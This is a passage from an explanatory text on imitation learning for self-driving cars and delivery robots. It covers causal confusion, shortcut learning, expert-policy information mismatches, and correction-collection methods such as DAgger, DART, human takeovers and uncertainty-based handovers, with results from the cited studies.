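Removing the speed reading altogether also causes problems, because a driver needs to know the current speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, left it out of their planner after preliminary tests in which including it did more harm, through causal confusion, than good. Their planner then seemed to infer its speed from the speed limit, and planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian on roads with higher limits. A network may also switch to a similar input. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, describes a policy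 that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity.

The company can also trim the recordings. If it keeps only the last three seconds of each stop, there are 30 stationary frames for every start instead of 300, and a missed start counts ten times as much in the average. It could get a similar effect by giving the starting frame more weight, as Suomela and colleagues did for sharp turns. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that cutting idle frames raised a robot arm's success rate from 5 to 49 per cent. The demonstrations had begun with the arm idle while the operator got ready, and policies trained on the full recordings often never started. Trimming made the error on held-out recordings slightly worse, because those recordings also contained idle frames, on which a policy that stayed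 still had a low error. A company that chose its policy by that error would have rejected the better one.

A delivery robot needs some demonstrations of waiting, however. Suomela and colleagues discarded every stationary stretch, which suits a robot whose only task is to reach a goal without getting stuck. If a robot has to cross roads, the same filtering could remove its only examples of waiting at a red light.

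### Why more information can make a policy worse

A policy might drive better without the speed reading, even though the reading is useful information. De Haan and colleagues explain this with their example of a brake light on the dashboard. A driver who has just braked is usually still braking a moment later, so in the recordings the light predicts the next action very well, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. But once the policy is driving, the light depends on the policy's own braking, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking.

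"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested how seeing the previous action affects a policy by adding that action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small digit on the screen. Policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted held-out expert actions better than the one that didn't, but scored lower when playing the game.

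Recordings alone may not reveal the true cause, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. De Haan and colleagues therefore experiment on the policy itself. Suppose the delivery robot has three inputs $X$: its brake light, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the slope of the pavement. A mask $G$ of three ones and zeros determines which inputs the policy can use, so there are $2^3=8$ possible masks. The method has three steps:

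1. Train a single network on the demonstrations with a random mask for each example. The network computes $\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\,G])$, where $\odot$ sets the hidden inputs to zero and the second $G$ tells the network which ones are hidden.
2. Let the policy drive with one mask for a whole episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from the mask, use it to choose more promising masks, and repeat.

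A policy whose mask keeps the brake light and hides the pedestrian fits the recordings well but causes collisions, so it gets a low reward. The method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes in two simulated tasks, rocking a car out of a valley and controlling a one-legged hopping robot. In a variant without rewards, the expert labels the situations on which the masked policies disagree most. This variant worked in the same two tasks but not in the Atari games.

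Another option is to hide inputs at random during training and then use all of them when driving. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the driving system ChauffeurNet did this with the car's past motion. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, random hiding helped in some tasks, but less than searching for the right mask.

Neither version of the search suits a busy pavement, because both require letting policies with the wrong masks drive. The number of masks also doubles with every input, so 30 inputs give about a billion. The linear model avoids trying them all, but it assumes each input contributes separately. A camera image also has no ready-made list of inputs, so de Haan and colleagues first compressed each game screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. They tested the method only in these simple settings.

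Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, judged the search impractical for driving and used a statistical test on the recordings instead. They compressed each overhead view of the scene into 128 numbers and kept the two whose past values improved predictions of the car's future speed, a criterion called Granger causality. In CARLA, a policy that set its speed from those two had over 75 per cent fewer failures from standing still than earlier methods, and over 30 per cent fewer collisions. The researchers count the two failures together because a policy can easily reduce one by increasing the other. For example, more throttle gets the car moving but also causes more collisions. Granger causality only tests prediction, so it identifies true causes only if the data include everything that affects the speed. If the inputs left out the pedestrian,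 a brake light could pass the test.

### Experts that see through vans

In a simulator, the usual expert is a program, because human driving is expensive to collect there. Researchers often give it perfect knowledge of the scene and then train a policy to copy it from camera images. This can go wrong even if the expert drives perfectly. Suppose one parked van in 50 hides a child who is about to step out. The expert knows which van it is and brakes in advance. In the camera image all the vans look alike. If the expert acts on the full state $s$ and the policy receives only the observation $o$, squared-error training pushes the policy towards the average

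$$\pi(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[a^*(s)\mid o\big]$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the expert's action. With full braking as 1 and none as 0, the average is 0.02, a touch of the brake at every van, which would not save the child. More data would only make the estimate of 0.02 more precise.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured how much such mismatches matter in CARLA. They distinguish three:

- Visibility: the expert reacts to things the policy's sensors cannot detect.
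- Uncertainty: the expert knows other vehicles' exact speeds, so it can safely leave very small gaps that the policy cannot judge.
- Intent: the expert follows a detailed route, while the policy receives only a distant target point.

In one study, researchers changed the expert to deal with visibility and uncertainty. The changed expert ignores pedestrians and traffic lights outside the camera's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic. The researchers then recorded the same amount of driving in the same places and trained the same model on it. On Longest6 v2, a set of routes about two kilometres long, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. (The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.) On Bench2Drive, a benchmark with short routes, the gain was only about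 1.4 points, perhaps because the model already scored 84 there.

The new expert drove no better than the old one. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and the new one completed slightly less of the routes. The policy's improvement must therefore come from how well it could learn from the new expert's driving. Each result is an average over three training runs, and the gain on the longer routes is well outside the spread between runs.

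Fixing the third mismatch required changes to the model. Given only one target point, the policy sometimes steered straight at it and ignored the traffic in between. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network processes the target and added the previous and next target points, which together raised the score to 42.1. The policy then left its route more often, because it had used the target to find its way back. Other researchers still build in the same mismatch, as in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), where the expert follows closely spaced points along the route and the policy gets a sparse version.

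Driving in new places remained difficult even with better demonstrations. A version trained on a larger dataset scored 14.7 in a large simulated town when its training data included that town, and 4.0 when it did not. An expert scored 58.5 on the same routes. The scores are adjusted for route length.

Nguyen and colleagues do not know whether the same approach would help with human demonstrations. Human operators cannot see through vans, but they may hear a bicycle bell that the robot has no microphone to detect, or remember which shop gets deliveries at nine. The company could at least have them drive using only the robot's own camera view. For staged encounters, it could follow *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), in which a scripted expert slows down before every place where a pedestrian might be hidden, but brakes hard only after one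 has appeared and a reaction delay has passed. Each such scene is paired with one without the pedestrian, in which the expert slows down in the same way and then drives on. The policy can therefore tell from its own view when to brake hard and when to slow down and drive on.

### One rigid driver or many inconsistent ones

A program also drives the same way every time. Gerstenecker and colleagues studied what a policy learns from such consistent driving. Their planner receives a list of nearby objects instead of images, so they could easily move a single object and see how the plan changed. The planner performed well, scoring slightly higher than its expert on Longest6 v2.

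The planner had learned several shortcuts. The expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in the recordings a car at an angle to its lane always had a clear road, and the planner learned to treat the angle as a sign that it could go. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees in front of oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. This resembles the stopped-car problem, except that the planner relies on the car's angle instead of its speed. At roadworks, the planner reacted to the cones rather than the warning sign in front of them, and it swerved even when the researchers had moved the whole obstacle into the opposite lane. It had also memorised one shape of lane change, and hit the obstacle if it started too close for that shape.

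Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend recording demonstrations with more varied obstacles, timings and expert behaviour. They did not train a planner on such data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Human operators naturally provide variety, but they also disagree. Suppose half of them pass a parked scooter by steering 20 degrees left and half by steering 20 degrees right. The average minimises squared error, but it would steer the vehicle straight into the scooter. With the absolute-difference loss, every angle between the two has the same total penalty, so the policy could still learn to steer straight ahead. The company could give operators a rule such as "pass on the road side", or tell the policy which style to follow. *TerraTransfer* (2026) does something similar to the latter without demonstrations, training simulated drivers with different priorities for speed, comfort and lane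 position and giving those priorities to the policy as an input. In recorded data, the operator's name could serve as that input. If each operator worked in only one district, though, the name would also identify the district, and the policy could use it as a shortcut.

Mixing human and scripted driving raises the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues added simulated data to real recordings but used it only to teach the network to recognise objects and roads, so that the scripted driving style would not conflict with the human one. This raised the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which combines safety, rule-following, progress and comfort, from 28.3 to 31.4 on the difficult test set of NAVSIM v2, which is based on real driving scenes.

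Some crowd-sourced operators are also careless. In *RoboCrowd* (2024), members of the public operated robot arms, and some made up their own tasks, such as trying to unwrap a sweet. The researchers reviewed the recordings by hand, marking play as 0 and grading each attempt at a real task from 1 to 3. This takes a lot of labour, but a simple filter that removes recordings of stationary robots would not catch somebody driving in circles for fun.

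### Learning from the car in the next lane

While one car waits at a red light, others nearby may be turning, merging or giving way. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, use those cars as extra demonstrators. They redraw the recorded scene from the other car's position and train the policy to copy its path. Because most cars drive straight most of the time, the researchers favour the ones that turn. They add up the changes in each car's heading, in radians, to get $h_i$, and select car $i$ with probability

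$$p_i=\frac{e^{h_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ favours turning more strongly. Take nine cars driving perfectly straight ($h=0$) and one making a right-angled turn ($h\approx1.57$). With $\tau=0.5$, the turning car has a weight of $e^{3.14}\approx23$ against 1 for each of the others, so its chance of selection is $23/32$, or 72 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in a random draw.

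They tested this with PLUTO, an existing imitation planner, on difficult scenes from nuPlan. The test was closed-loop, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements without reacting. With up to one extra vehicle per scene, the scores out of 100 were:

| Training scenes | No extra vehicles | Extra vehicles, turning favoured ($\tau=0.5$) | Extra vehicles at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 49.6 |
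| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 |

The extra vehicles clearly helped at 10,000 scenes, but choosing them carefully worked no better than drawing them at random. At 1,000 scenes the choice seemed to matter a great deal. Adding two vehicles per scene raised the 1,000-scene score to 65.7, higher than the score for 10,000 scenes without extra vehicles, yet at 10,000 scenes the second vehicle lowered the score from 72.2 to 66.7. Sonmez and colleagues give one score per setting with no spread, and given how much Codevilla's policies varied with the seed, some of these differences are probably noise.

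The method is also limited to vehicles that stay within 50 metres and in view throughout the scene, and it has to estimate properties such as their wheelbase. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those drivers may be unsafe, and a selection rule that favours sharp changes of direction could well pick out the reckless ones. The method would be harder for the delivery company to use, because most of the traffic around its robot is pedestrians, who step over kerbs and squeeze past scooters in ways that a wheeled robot cannot copy.

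### Shortcuts in recent planners

Newer planners have larger networks and far more data than Codevilla's, but they still learn shortcuts. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, a planner trained by imitation on real driving. They removed each nearby road user in turn from the planner's internal list and measured how far the planned path moved. Separately, they calculated from positions and speeds whether that road user could affect the car. On average, removing a relevant road user moved the path 9.5 times as far as removing an irrelevant one. In some frames, however, removing an irrelevant road user moved the path as far as removing a hazard did. This problem barely affects the usual open-loop scores, partly because they depend mostly on the car's own recorded speed.

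The figure of 9.5 suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right things. The geometric test is also stricter than a good driver's judgement. An ice-cream van parked well off the road cannot hit anyone, but it is a sensible reason to slow down.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested whether planners avoid shortcuts if they reason in words before acting, as some researchers hope. Oh and Lee trained five vision-language models on videos of accidents to explain what would have prevented each accident, then choose whether to stop, slow down or maintain speed. Most of the models became more cautious. One model's accuracy rose from 22 to 46 per cent in cases that called for stopping, but fell from 59 to 45 per cent in cases that called for maintaining speed. When Oh and Lee masked objects in the videos, people changed their decisions only if the masked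 object had caused the accident. The models changed theirs about as often when the object was irrelevant as when it had caused the accident.

Robots that follow directions in everyday language have a version of the stopped-car problem too. *MOON* (2026) tested four such policies in simulated buildings, comparing runs from the same position with and without the policy's history of what it had seen. For policies that had just strayed more than two metres from the route, clearing the history raised the success rate from 13.7 to 28.6 per cent. When a policy had just stepped forward at that point, an ideal navigator would continue straight ahead in only 2 per cent of cases. The policies did so in 48 per cent of cases with the history and 11 per cent without it. A history from a different building did almost as much harm as the real one, so the presence of a history seems to matter more than its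 content.

But policies that were still on the route did much worse without their history, and their success rate fell from 76.0 to 48.3 per cent. *MOON* therefore adds a module that clears the history only when it predicts that the robot is lost, and a second module, trained by reinforcement learning, that then takes over the steering. Together they raised overall success by 5.2 percentage points on the main benchmark.

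Most of these remedies address one specific shortcut. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is meant to be more general. It adds a module that adjusts for typical driving contexts during training, and reports better robustness to biased data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), however, calls these shortcuts "a standing hazard of imitation learning", whether they are best described as causal confusion or covariate shift, and finds that no specific fix has been shown to carry over from one shortcut to another. The general remedy it recognises is to ask the expert for the right action while the policy is driving, which is expensive.

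## Collecting corrections for situations the policy gets itself into

Like Pomerleau's recordings of good drivers, the Newtown recordings contain hardly any examples of steering back from the edge, and more hours of the same driving would not fix this. To give the policy examples of recovery, the company has to keep collecting data after it has trained a first version, and decide who or what picks the moments to record.

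### How small errors add up

Suppose the robot makes 100 steering decisions on a stretch of pavement, and the policy picks the wrong action in one of every thousand situations the operators recorded. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the robot would average 0.1 mistakes per stretch. But errors compound, because a mistake takes the robot into situations that no operator recorded, where another mistake is more likely.

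In the worst case, the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. With $T$ steps and an error rate of $\epsilon$ at each one, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, and it spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

or about 5 in this example. The total can be higher if the mistakes come early. A policy that goes wrong at the very first step in a tenth of runs, and nowhere else on the expert's route, has the same average error rate of 0.001, but it loses $0.1\times100=10$ steps per run. This is the limit that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Ross and colleagues state it as

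$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the possible damage.

Less extreme cases also come fairly close to the limit. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. They give the expected number of mistakes as

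$$\frac{T}{2}+\frac12-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

which is about 4.7 for the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.001.

The bound is much lower for a policy that has learned to act correctly in the situations it causes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

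$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

The proof replaces the policy with the expert on the last step of the run, then on the last two, and so on. Each change lowers the cost by at most $u$, and only if the policy and the expert would have acted differently, which happens with average probability $\epsilon$. With $u=1$, the bound for 100 steps is 0.1 instead of 10. If a mistake adds the cost of five steps, so that $u=5$, the bound is 0.5.

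The hundredfold difference is partly an artefact of using the same value of $\epsilon$ in both bounds. In the first bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states, and in the second it is the rate on the policy's own states, which are usually harder. If the policy's error rate on those states were 0.02, the second bound would be 2. Both bounds assume that the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, and the second only helps if the expert can recover quickly. $u$ is small for steering ten centimetres too far left, but it is close to $T$ for driving off the kerb and tipping over, and the second bound then has no advantage.

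### When the growth is slower, and when it is faster

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap between a policy's performance and the expert's can grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of a run, $T$. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If $p$ is the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, the gap is at most $Tp$. In the older analysis, $p$ can itself grow with $T$, which gives $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that $p$ need only depend on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies the learner chooses from, so the gap grows in proportion to $T$. They also show that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this.

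Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and follows the same rule at every step. The expert's policy must also be among those the learner can choose from. Delivery operators would often break these conditions, since they disagree about which side of a scooter to pass and can hear bicycle bells that the robot can't. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary. They also expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to explain.

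Steering adds a further problem because it is continuous. If the operator steers 3.70 degrees and the policy 3.71, the bounds above count the policy as wrong, although it drives well. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. In their construction, the recordings fit two different machines, so it is impossible to tell from them which one the policy is controlling, and the corrections that steady one machine would destabilise the other. If a deviation grew by 5 per cent per step, one millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

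This is a worst case, and longer runs made no difference when Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify several ways to avoid it, including sufficiently varied expert data and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) report in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that fairly short chunks are enough if the machine settles by itself after a disturbance. Chunking needs no new data, but a delivery robot that commits to eight actions at ten per second does not react for 0.8 seconds, during which a child running at three metres per second covers 2.4 metres. If the machine does not settle by itself, the company has to change the data.

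### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to train a policy on the states it visits. The delivery company would use it as follows:

1. Operators drive the robot, and the company trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives. Optionally, the operator controls a random share of the steps, which shrinks from round to round.
3. The operator labels every state the robot visited with the action they would have taken there.
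4. The company adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. A simple linear controller copied a person's steering from a tiny image of the game. With ordinary cloning, extra laps by the person did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and it never fell after 15.

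In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so it never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to jump free.

The early rounds introduce their own sampling bias. A weak policy visits many states that a good one never would, and DAgger keeps them all. If the robot spends a minute wedged against a scooter, at ten frames a second, it adds 600 nearly identical pairs with the label "reverse". They carry as much weight in the loss as a minute of crossing roads. In the Mario test, the average distance was 3,030 when the expert controlled half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, compared with 2,980 when the policy played alone. Ross and colleagues suspect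 that the expert helped by freeing Mario from places where he would have produced many repeated examples. The difference is small, and the company could get much the same benefit by ending a run once the robot has been stuck for a few seconds.

Labelling also takes a lot of work. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that DAgger needs an expert label for every state it collects. An hour of driving at ten frames a second would require 36,000 labels. Their variant, SafeDAgger, trains a second model to predict the policy's errors and requests labels for only a subset of states. Sampled-DAgger, from *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2017), queries its expert, a control program, only where the policy's output deviates critically. These filters reduce the number of labels needed, but they also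 skew the data towards emergencies and leave any fault they miss uncorrected.

A program can supply thousands of corrections without getting tired, but people find it difficult to steer a vehicle that only sometimes obeys them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) argue that randomly switching control between the driver and the policy deprives drivers of feedback and makes it hard to drive naturally. Their 12 participants did not rate this kind of collection as significantly harder than the alternatives, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

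### Disturbing the expert's controls

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) collects corrections without having a weak policy drive. The operator drives while software adds random noise to the controls. The robot swerves slightly and the operator corrects it, so the recordings include recoveries from small errors. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose for ALVINN, but software also had to compute the corrections.

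Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, try to match the noise to the mistakes the finished policy will make. They cannot know those in advance, so they train a policy on the demonstrations so far, measure how its controls differ from the expert's, and use noise with covariance

$$\Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

in the next batch. Here $\hat\Sigma$ contains the average squared differences for each control and their cross-products, $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the squared differences, and $\alpha$ is a guess at the final policy's total error over a run. The division by the trace means that $\alpha$ alone sets the total amount of noise, while the measured errors only determine how to share it out. If steering accounts for 90 per cent of the squared error and throttle for 10 per cent, steering gets 90 per cent of the noise variance. With a single control, the formula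 reduces to $\alpha/T$ and the measurements drop out altogether, so a bad guess at $\alpha$ matters a great deal.

In simulated walking tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. While collecting data for a simulated humanoid, DART lowered the expert's total reward by 5 per cent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned 80 per cent less than the expert. When four people trained a real robot to reach for objects in clutter, it performed on average 62 per cent better with DART than with behaviour cloning.

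The noise covers only some of the ways a policy goes wrong. It averages zero, so it pushes the robot left as often as right. If the Newtown policy always cuts corners to the left, half of the recoveries start from positions it will never reach. Small jolts also don't reproduce a wrong turn at a junction or a failure to start after a red light. Laskey and colleagues also assume in their analysis that noise does not change the expert's behaviour, which they admit may be untrue of people. An operator whose robot keeps twitching near pedestrians may well slow down, and the policy would then learn to drive slowly near pedestrians even when no noise is added.

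Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that one round of noisy demonstrations can be enough, with no further questions to the expert, provided the expert and the machine respond smoothly to small changes. The disturbances push the robot furthest in exactly the directions in which errors would grow, so the expert demonstrates the corrections that matter most. The company would have to get two details right:

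- The label must be the action the operator intended, without the added noise.
- Some of the runs must have no noise at all.

If every run is noisy, the robot drifts from the path the expert would normally take. In the worst case, this causes an error that more data cannot remove and that grows with the fourth power of the noise level.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, simple noise worked as well as the more elaborate methods for making a two-legged "cheetah" run, provided there was enough noise. On the humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than simple noise. The researchers attribute this to DAgger's early policies being poor and to DART shaping the noise too aggressively.

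### Human takeovers

A company that already employs people to watch its robots can collect corrections more cheaply by recording what those people do when they take over. In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a system around such takeovers for a vision-language-action model, a language model that takes in camera images and outputs driving decisions. They first trained the model on questions and answers about driving, then let it drive in an immersive simulator. When it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene with a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when the situation became dangerous.

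Each takeover yields a pair of actions for the same images $x$: the driver's action $y^+$ and the model's own action $y^-$. Fang and colleagues train on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that needs no hand-written reward. The model gives each action a score $g$, which determines the probability that it prefers the driver's choice:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y^+)-g(x,y^-)\,]\big)$$

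where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply the preference responds to the difference. Training raises this probability. Unlike cloning, it therefore uses the mistake as well as the correction.

Before this training, when the car in front changed lanes and revealed a broken-down vehicle, the model kept its speed and braked too late. Afterwards, it changed lanes in time. On a small subset of Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 53.3 to 72.2 and the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. There is also some evidence that the corrections generalise. After training on a takeover in a scene where a pedestrian stepped out of roadside bushes, the model slowed down in a Bench2Drive scene where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped car.

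The comparison with other systems is weaker, because most of their scores come from the full benchmark. Even the improvement over the original model may come partly from extra training on difficult scenes, which ordinary demonstrations might have provided too.

Takeovers record only the dangers that a supervisor notices. If the Newtown robot passes a van too fast and no child steps out, nobody intervenes and the data contain no correction. Smaller faults, such as hesitating at every doorway, may never seem worth a takeover. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) similarly warns that experts who rely on their own judgement will not collect enough unsafe and near-collision states.

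Corrections can also come too late. A supervisor who waits until half a metre from a scooter to take over demonstrates an emergency stop, when the policy needed to learn to steer earlier. The company could have someone relabel the few seconds before each takeover. It should also avoid treating the absence of a takeover as approval.

The supervisor's temperament also affects the data. Fang and colleagues report that their safety drivers tended to be cautious, and suggest this is one reason the model did not beat every competing model on efficiency and comfort. Replaying failures may add to this caution, since a driver who expects a crash will probably brake earlier than one on an ordinary trip.

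### Handing over when the policy is unsure

Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning (UAIL), the method of Cui and colleagues, lets the policy ask for help before anything visibly goes wrong. The network processes each camera image 20 times with a different random part of it switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the outputs disagree, the policy probably has too little experience of such scenes. Cui and colleagues sort the outputs into classes and calculate

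$$U=\big[\,TD\cdot H\cdot VR+\lambda\,SD\,\big]^2$$

where $VR$ is the share of outputs that differ from the most common one, $H$ is their entropy (a measure of how spread out they are), $SD$ is their average distance from the most common output, $TD$ measures how much the outputs have changed since the previous frame, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. When the total over a short window passes a threshold, a person takes control.

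To test UAIL in CARLA, they started with an existing set of human driving and added the same amount of data in several different ways. For each of the three interactive methods, the participants drove for two hours in total. The trained policies then had to handle junctions in the training town and in a new one:

| Data added | Infraction rate during collection | Success in training town | Success in new town |
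|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 24% |
| Ordinary human driving | – | 52% | 34% |
| Policy controls a random 40% of the driving | 20.1% | 58% | 44% |
| Random noise on a person's steering | 19.5% | 73% | 51% |
| Handover when uncertain (UAIL) | 13.8% | 74% | 61% |

In both towns, all three interactive methods beat training on the same amount of ordinary driving. UAIL also caused the fewest infractions during collection, which is a considerable advantage on a real pavement. Its lead over random noise is less certain. The two were level in the training town, and the ten-point gap in the new town is well within the variation that Codevilla and colleagues found between random seeds in the same simulator. The experiment also used simplified, one-round versions of DAgger and DART, so it does not show that UAIL beats the full version of either method.

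This trigger misses confident errors. If all 20 outputs agree, $H$, $VR$ and $SD$ are all zero, so $U$ is zero too, even if the policy is about to hit a scooter. The outputs are likely to agree if the policy has learned a spurious correlation that held throughout its training data, such as one with the position of Newtown's red cycle lane. The measure also rose only slightly in an unfamiliar town, from an average of 0.788 in the training town to 0.820. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but would hand over control more often, and the best threshold differed between left turns, right turns and driving straight on.

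*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* combines the policy's confidence with how closely its output matches the expert's. Disagreement with the expert can reveal a confident error, but finding it requires the expert's action at every step, which is easy for a program to provide but tiring for a person. The delivery company could have an operator shadow the robot on a random sample of trips, including ones where the policy seems confident. Uncertainty can also help a company choose among existing recordings, although no one can then step in and demonstrate a recovery.

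### Practising recovery without a live expert

Old recordings can also supply the corrections. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, put a policy into simulated versions of recorded drives. The policy controls its own car, while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. At each step the policy earns a reward for being close to where the human driver was at that moment:

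$$r=0.7\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\Big)+0.3\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|v-v^*|}{4}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the distance from the human's position, $\kappa$ is how far the human moved in that step, and $v$ and $v^*$ are the two speeds in metres per second. (A tiny constant added to $\kappa$ avoids division by zero when the human is stationary.) If the human moved one metre and the policy is one metre off and 2 m/s too slow, the reward is about 0.68 out of 1. Reinforcement learning then raises the total, so a policy that has drifted learns to return, although nobody has labelled the states it drifted into.

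Canevaro and colleagues compare this with DAgger, because both train the policy on states it reaches itself. But the feedback here is less specific than an operator's. An operator would tell the robot to steer five degrees right, while the reward shows only that the robot has strayed, so the robot has to find the correction by trial and error. That took 100 million simulated steps and about 4.7 times as much computing as cloning.

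Their main test used nuPlan scenes in which the other vehicles, unlike those in training, reacted to the car. A small network scored 32.4 out of 100 after behaviour cloning and 86.5 after the new training. The best earlier planner based on imitation scored 83.3. The 54-point gain exaggerates the benefit, though, because established planners have better ways of learning from recordings than plain cloning. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their training to adapted versions of three such planners, the gains were much smaller:

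| Network | Original training | Closed-loop training on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP | 32.4 | 86.5 |
| PlanTF | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| PLUTO | 78.1 | 83.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 86.1 |

The robustness results are stronger evidence that the policy had learned to recover. With substantial noise added to its controls, DriveMLP still scored above 82, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40, even though half of that planner's training examples were artificial recoveries. Canevaro and colleagues argue that practice adapts to a policy's particular weaknesses in a way that fixed disturbances cannot. The training may also weaken shortcuts like the one behind the stopped-car problem, because a policy that stays still because its speed is zero loses reward as soon as the human drives off. Information about the car's own motion improved DriveMLP's score but lowered Diffusion Planner's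 by almost ten points.

This method has a collection bias too, because it can only teach recoveries close to the recorded path. The other road users do not react to the car, so their behaviour no longer makes sense once the car is far from where the human was. The simulator therefore ends a run after a collision, when the car leaves the drivable area, or when its speed differs too much from the human's. The reward also penalises sensible alternatives, such as overtaking where the human waited.

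The evidence on unfamiliar situations is mixed. On InterPlan, which adds rare and difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes, DriveMLP scored 37.1 and PLUTO scored 49.3 on the official 80 scenes, but the two were level on a larger set of 335. nuPlan's training and test scenes come from the same four cities, so the main scores do not measure generalisation to new places. DriveMLP also receives a list of objects and a map instead of camera images, and has not driven a real car.

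An earlier system trained on recordings did go on to drive a real car. For *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021), Wang, Amini and colleagues recorded about 90 minutes of driving in a garage and on rural roads. Their simulator used estimated depth to redraw each camera image from positions the human driver had never occupied, and added artificial cars. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to follow and overtake these cars, including from awkward angles and after near misses. The policy then overtook in a full-size car at about 15 km/h, on a test track that wasn't in its training data. The redrawn images become less accurate further from the original route, so this simulator also had to end runs that strayed too far.

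The delivery company could build something similar from its Newtown recordings and let the robot practise returning from the kerb thousands of times without endangering anybody. But the recorded pedestrians wouldn't react to the robot, whereas people on Oldtown's narrow pavements would often step aside, wait or wave it through. To practise for that, the robot would need simulated people who respond to it. The company could perhaps create them through self-play, in which simulated agents learn by interacting with one another.

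## Letting an agent explore to gather its own experience

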